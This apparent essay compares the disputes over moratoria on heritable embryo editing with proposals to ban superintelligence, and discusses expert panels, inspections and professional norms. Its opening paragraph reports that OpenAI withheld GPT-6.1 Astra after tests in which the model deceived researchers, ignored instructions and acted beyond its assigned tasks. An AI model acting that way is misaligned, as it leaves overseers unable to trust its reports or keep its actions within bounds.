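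In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). In tests, the model did not always follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

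OpenAI gave up an expected product, GPT-6.1, for safety reasons, which many sceptics would not have predicted. But it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It had also trained GPT-6.1 before deciding not to release it, and a limit on compute could have made the training itself an offence.

Vermeer's condition is therefore partly met. Leading companies and many of their staff now publicly agree that AI could become too dangerous to develop at full speed. They have not agreed to a prohibition, and Amodei opposes even a general pause.

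### The split over a moratorium on edited babies

Geneticists never fully agreed either. In March 2019, four months after He Jiankui's announcement, a group led by the geneticist Eric Lander called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. The group included Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, and Paul Berg, who had helped organise Asilomar. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, strongly supported the call.

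Jennifer Doudna, the other main CRISPR pioneer, opposed the moratorium. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* quotes her as preferring "strict regulation that precludes use" until scientists and society had resolved the open questions. She objected that a moratorium had no definite length and no path to responsible use. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore, George Daley of Harvard Medical School and George Church also opposed it. They argued that nobody could enforce a moratorium, and that it was unclear how long it would last and who could end it.

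The objection about length was partly unfair, because Lander's group had proposed a fixed period of five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if there had been a robust international debate, the country had made a well-informed judgement that the use was justified, and its society broadly agreed. If governments had adopted the proposal at once, the fixed period would have ended in 2024, before Preventive announced its funding.

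Kaan and colleagues make the stronger objection that researchers might move to the countries with the weakest rules. They also expect the science to overtake a treaty while it is still being negotiated.

Doudna and Lander's group disagreed about the form of the restraint, but both wanted to prevent anyone from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy for the time being. That was enough agreement to condemn He Jiankui. The AI companies and the people who want a ban on superintelligence are further apart, because they disagree about whether the work should continue at all.

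### Egli's preprint and the argument from safety

Opposition to edited babies has relied heavily on the danger to the child, and that danger is shrinking. The best recent evidence is *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Dieter Egli. His team posted it as a preprint, before peer review, in June 2026, and *Nature* published it in September. The team injected fertilised eggs with a base editor aimed at two places in the genome. One was PCSK9, a gene whose loss lowers cholesterol. The other was a pair of fetal haemoglobin genes, HBG1 and HBG2, which can relieve sickle cell disease if they stay active in adults. For comparison, the team used ordinary CRISPR at the same places in other embryos.

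CRISPR did a lot of damage. When the team tried to copy the DNA around the target sites, 17 of 48 attempts produced nothing, probably because the cell had lost that stretch of DNA or had not repaired the cut. After base editing, all 151 samples produced a fragment of the normal size. The chromosomes carrying the two targets were intact in all 117 cells checked. Jerabek and colleagues call heritable editing with CRISPR-Cas9, the method He Jiankui chose, "a highly implausible proposition".

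Base editing still had serious faults. Seven of nine embryos were mosaic at the PCSK9 site, with some cells edited differently from others. The haemoglobin edit also changed DNA at 11 of the 14 other sites where the team suspected it might, and at the worst of these it altered about 37 per cent of the DNA copies they read. The PCSK9 edit caused almost no such errors, so a careful choice of target can avoid many of them. The team writes that clinical use "remains premature" and that neither edit would meet the national academies' current criteria for heritable editing.

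In AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), Egli expects the study to discourage inappropriate clinical use because it demonstrates the risks. It may do so for now, but it also removes one of the most alarming objections. It suggests a way to reduce another, mosaicism, which might be prevented by injecting the editor about 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation, before the embryo copies its DNA. Other researchers are making progress too. Nature Asia's *Base editing reveals essential factor in human embryogenesis* (2026) describes a separate study, published in June, that used base editing in human embryos to investigate a gene called NANOG.

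Scientists disagree on whether Egli's team broke a norm. When colleagues disagree about what a norm forbids, a researcher can easily break it without losing their respect. The 2015 summit committee had encouraged laboratory work on embryos that would not be implanted. Columbia's ethics committee had overseen the research, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026). But in 2025 three scientific organisations, including the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, which ctrlalthuman describes as covering the editing of embryos. The society's chief executive said the work went against that moratorium, and ctrlalthuman reports no other consequence.

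Some scientists think the norm is already weakening. The base-editing researcher Alexis Komor told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). The same month, the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler renewed his call for a temporary moratorium.

Vermeer cites a review of scientific moratoria by Valerie Bonham, who found that people often settle on questions of safety because they cannot resolve the ethical ones. That makes agreement easier to reach, but the agreement lasts only as long as the risk does. If base editing became safe, scientists who had objected only to the risk would have no reason to object, and those who oppose any redesign of children would have to oppose it alone. An AI norm based only on the danger of losing control would have the same weakness, and the first challenge to it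 would come from a company that claimed to have solved the control problem.

### Who could certify a consensus

Baltimore, Daley and Church asked who could end a moratorium. The question applies equally to the consensus conditions on embryo editing and superintelligence, because someone has to decide when the experts agree and the public accepts the activity. Egli told *The New York Times* (Zimmer, 2026) that a scientist can provide data for the discussion but should then let others take over, though he did not name them.

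Genetics at least has institutions with long experience of collecting scientific opinion, such as the national academies and the World Health Organization (WHO). Vermeer thinks their guidance worked because it reflected norms that researchers already held. After the 2019 split, both declined to recommend a strict moratorium and instead published mechanisms for governing heritable editing, including criteria for clinical trials. A national regulator could apply these criteria to editing for a single disease, and a parliament could vote on whether to allow it, as Britain's did with mitochondrial donation.

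Kaan and colleagues would drop the demand for "broad societal consensus" because much of the world is too poor to take part in the debate. They prefer what they call an informed adaptive consensus, which people working in the field would revise as evidence arrived. That would be much easier to certify, but it would give most influence to people who may profit from the answer. Three of Egli's co-authors list an affiliation with Genomic Prediction, a company that sells genetic tests for embryos. That would be a reason to keep the three off a panel that decided when clinics could start, though it doesn't discredit their data, which count against immediate clinical use.

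The same problem is worse in AI, because many of the leading experts work for the companies that a ban would restrain and own shares in them. Outsiders are more independent but know less about the newest models. The investigators who examined the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI itself judged that GPT-6.1 was not good enough and that GPT-6.2 was. Experts who are independent of the companies may not be neutral either. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, signed the call for a prohibition.

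The choice of experts could decide whether a ban ends. Suppose ending it requires 80 per cent of a panel to agree that superintelligence can be built safely, and 95 per cent of company experts agree but only 50 per cent of independent experts do. A panel made up mostly of company experts could then end the ban even though half of the independent experts do not agree.

| Company experts on the panel | Share of the panel that agrees | Does the ban end? |
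|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% | No |
| 50% | 73% | No |
| 70% | 82% | Yes |

A sensible safeguard would be to require 80 per cent agreement in each group separately, so that the companies could not outvote the independent experts. This would make the ban harder to end, though, and would give opponents of AI a reason to fill the independent group with their allies, so a neutral body would have to choose its members.

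Vermeer suggests that the US National Academies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could help build agreement in the United States, because companies and universities trust them. For international work he suggests an organisation like the WHO. None of these bodies could certify safety as directly as a panel on embryo editing, which could examine edited animals and embryos before it allowed a pregnancy. A panel on superintelligence would have to judge a system that nobody had built.

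### Combining a norm with inspections

A norm would reduce the number of people who try to break a ban, and inspectors would stop some of those who still try. In the earlier example, 50 companies and states each had a 2 per cent chance of trying to break the ban, and inspectors stopped 90 per cent of attempts in time. Suppose a norm also halved the number of attempts.

| Restraint | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
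|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Norm only | 39% |
| Inspections only | 10% |
| Both | 5% |

To be as effective as the inspections, the norm would have to prevent 90 per cent of attempts. Together they would then reduce the chance to about 1 per cent. A norm that strong seems unlikely among companies that stand to gain so much, and it would do little to restrain a government that believed its rival was cheating.

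Professional norms would be most useful where inspectors are least able to detect violations. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit research that makes AI training more efficient, but inspectors would struggle to find such work because it can be done on a few chips or a whiteboard. Researchers could decline to do it, reviewers could reject papers about it, and colleagues could report it. Disapproval alone doesn't make people report, as He Jiankui's confidants showed, so an AI norm would have to include a duty to speak up.

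Commercial pressure can destroy a norm that once worked, and Vermeer gives the example of encryption. In 1979 the US National Security Agency opened talks with universities, which accepted a limited security review of cryptography research. Over the next two decades, banks, online shops and hospitals began to need strong encryption, and export limits began to hurt American software companies. The agreement largely collapsed, and the government dismantled most of the controls within a few years of a critical 1996 report. AI companies are already far more valuable than the encryption business was when those talks began.

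A taboo can also restrain too much. Bourgon thinks fear held back nuclear power far more than its risks justified, and calls this a tragedy. Laws can include an end date or conditions for lifting them, but repealing a law doesn't end people's disgust. Supporters who want a ban on superintelligence to end once the technology is safe would need to keep the norm tied to that condition.

Bourgon expects a full agreement to take time. He would start with something the United States and China could check easily, such as a promise that their companies will not openly release models that are dangerously good at finding software flaws. This would give the two governments some practice in making agreements about AI, and it would help a professional norm form by giving researchers in both countries a shared rule to defend. If Ho's best guess about training efficiency is right, limits on chips could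 become much less effective in about three years, after which a ban would depend much more on what researchers were willing to do.
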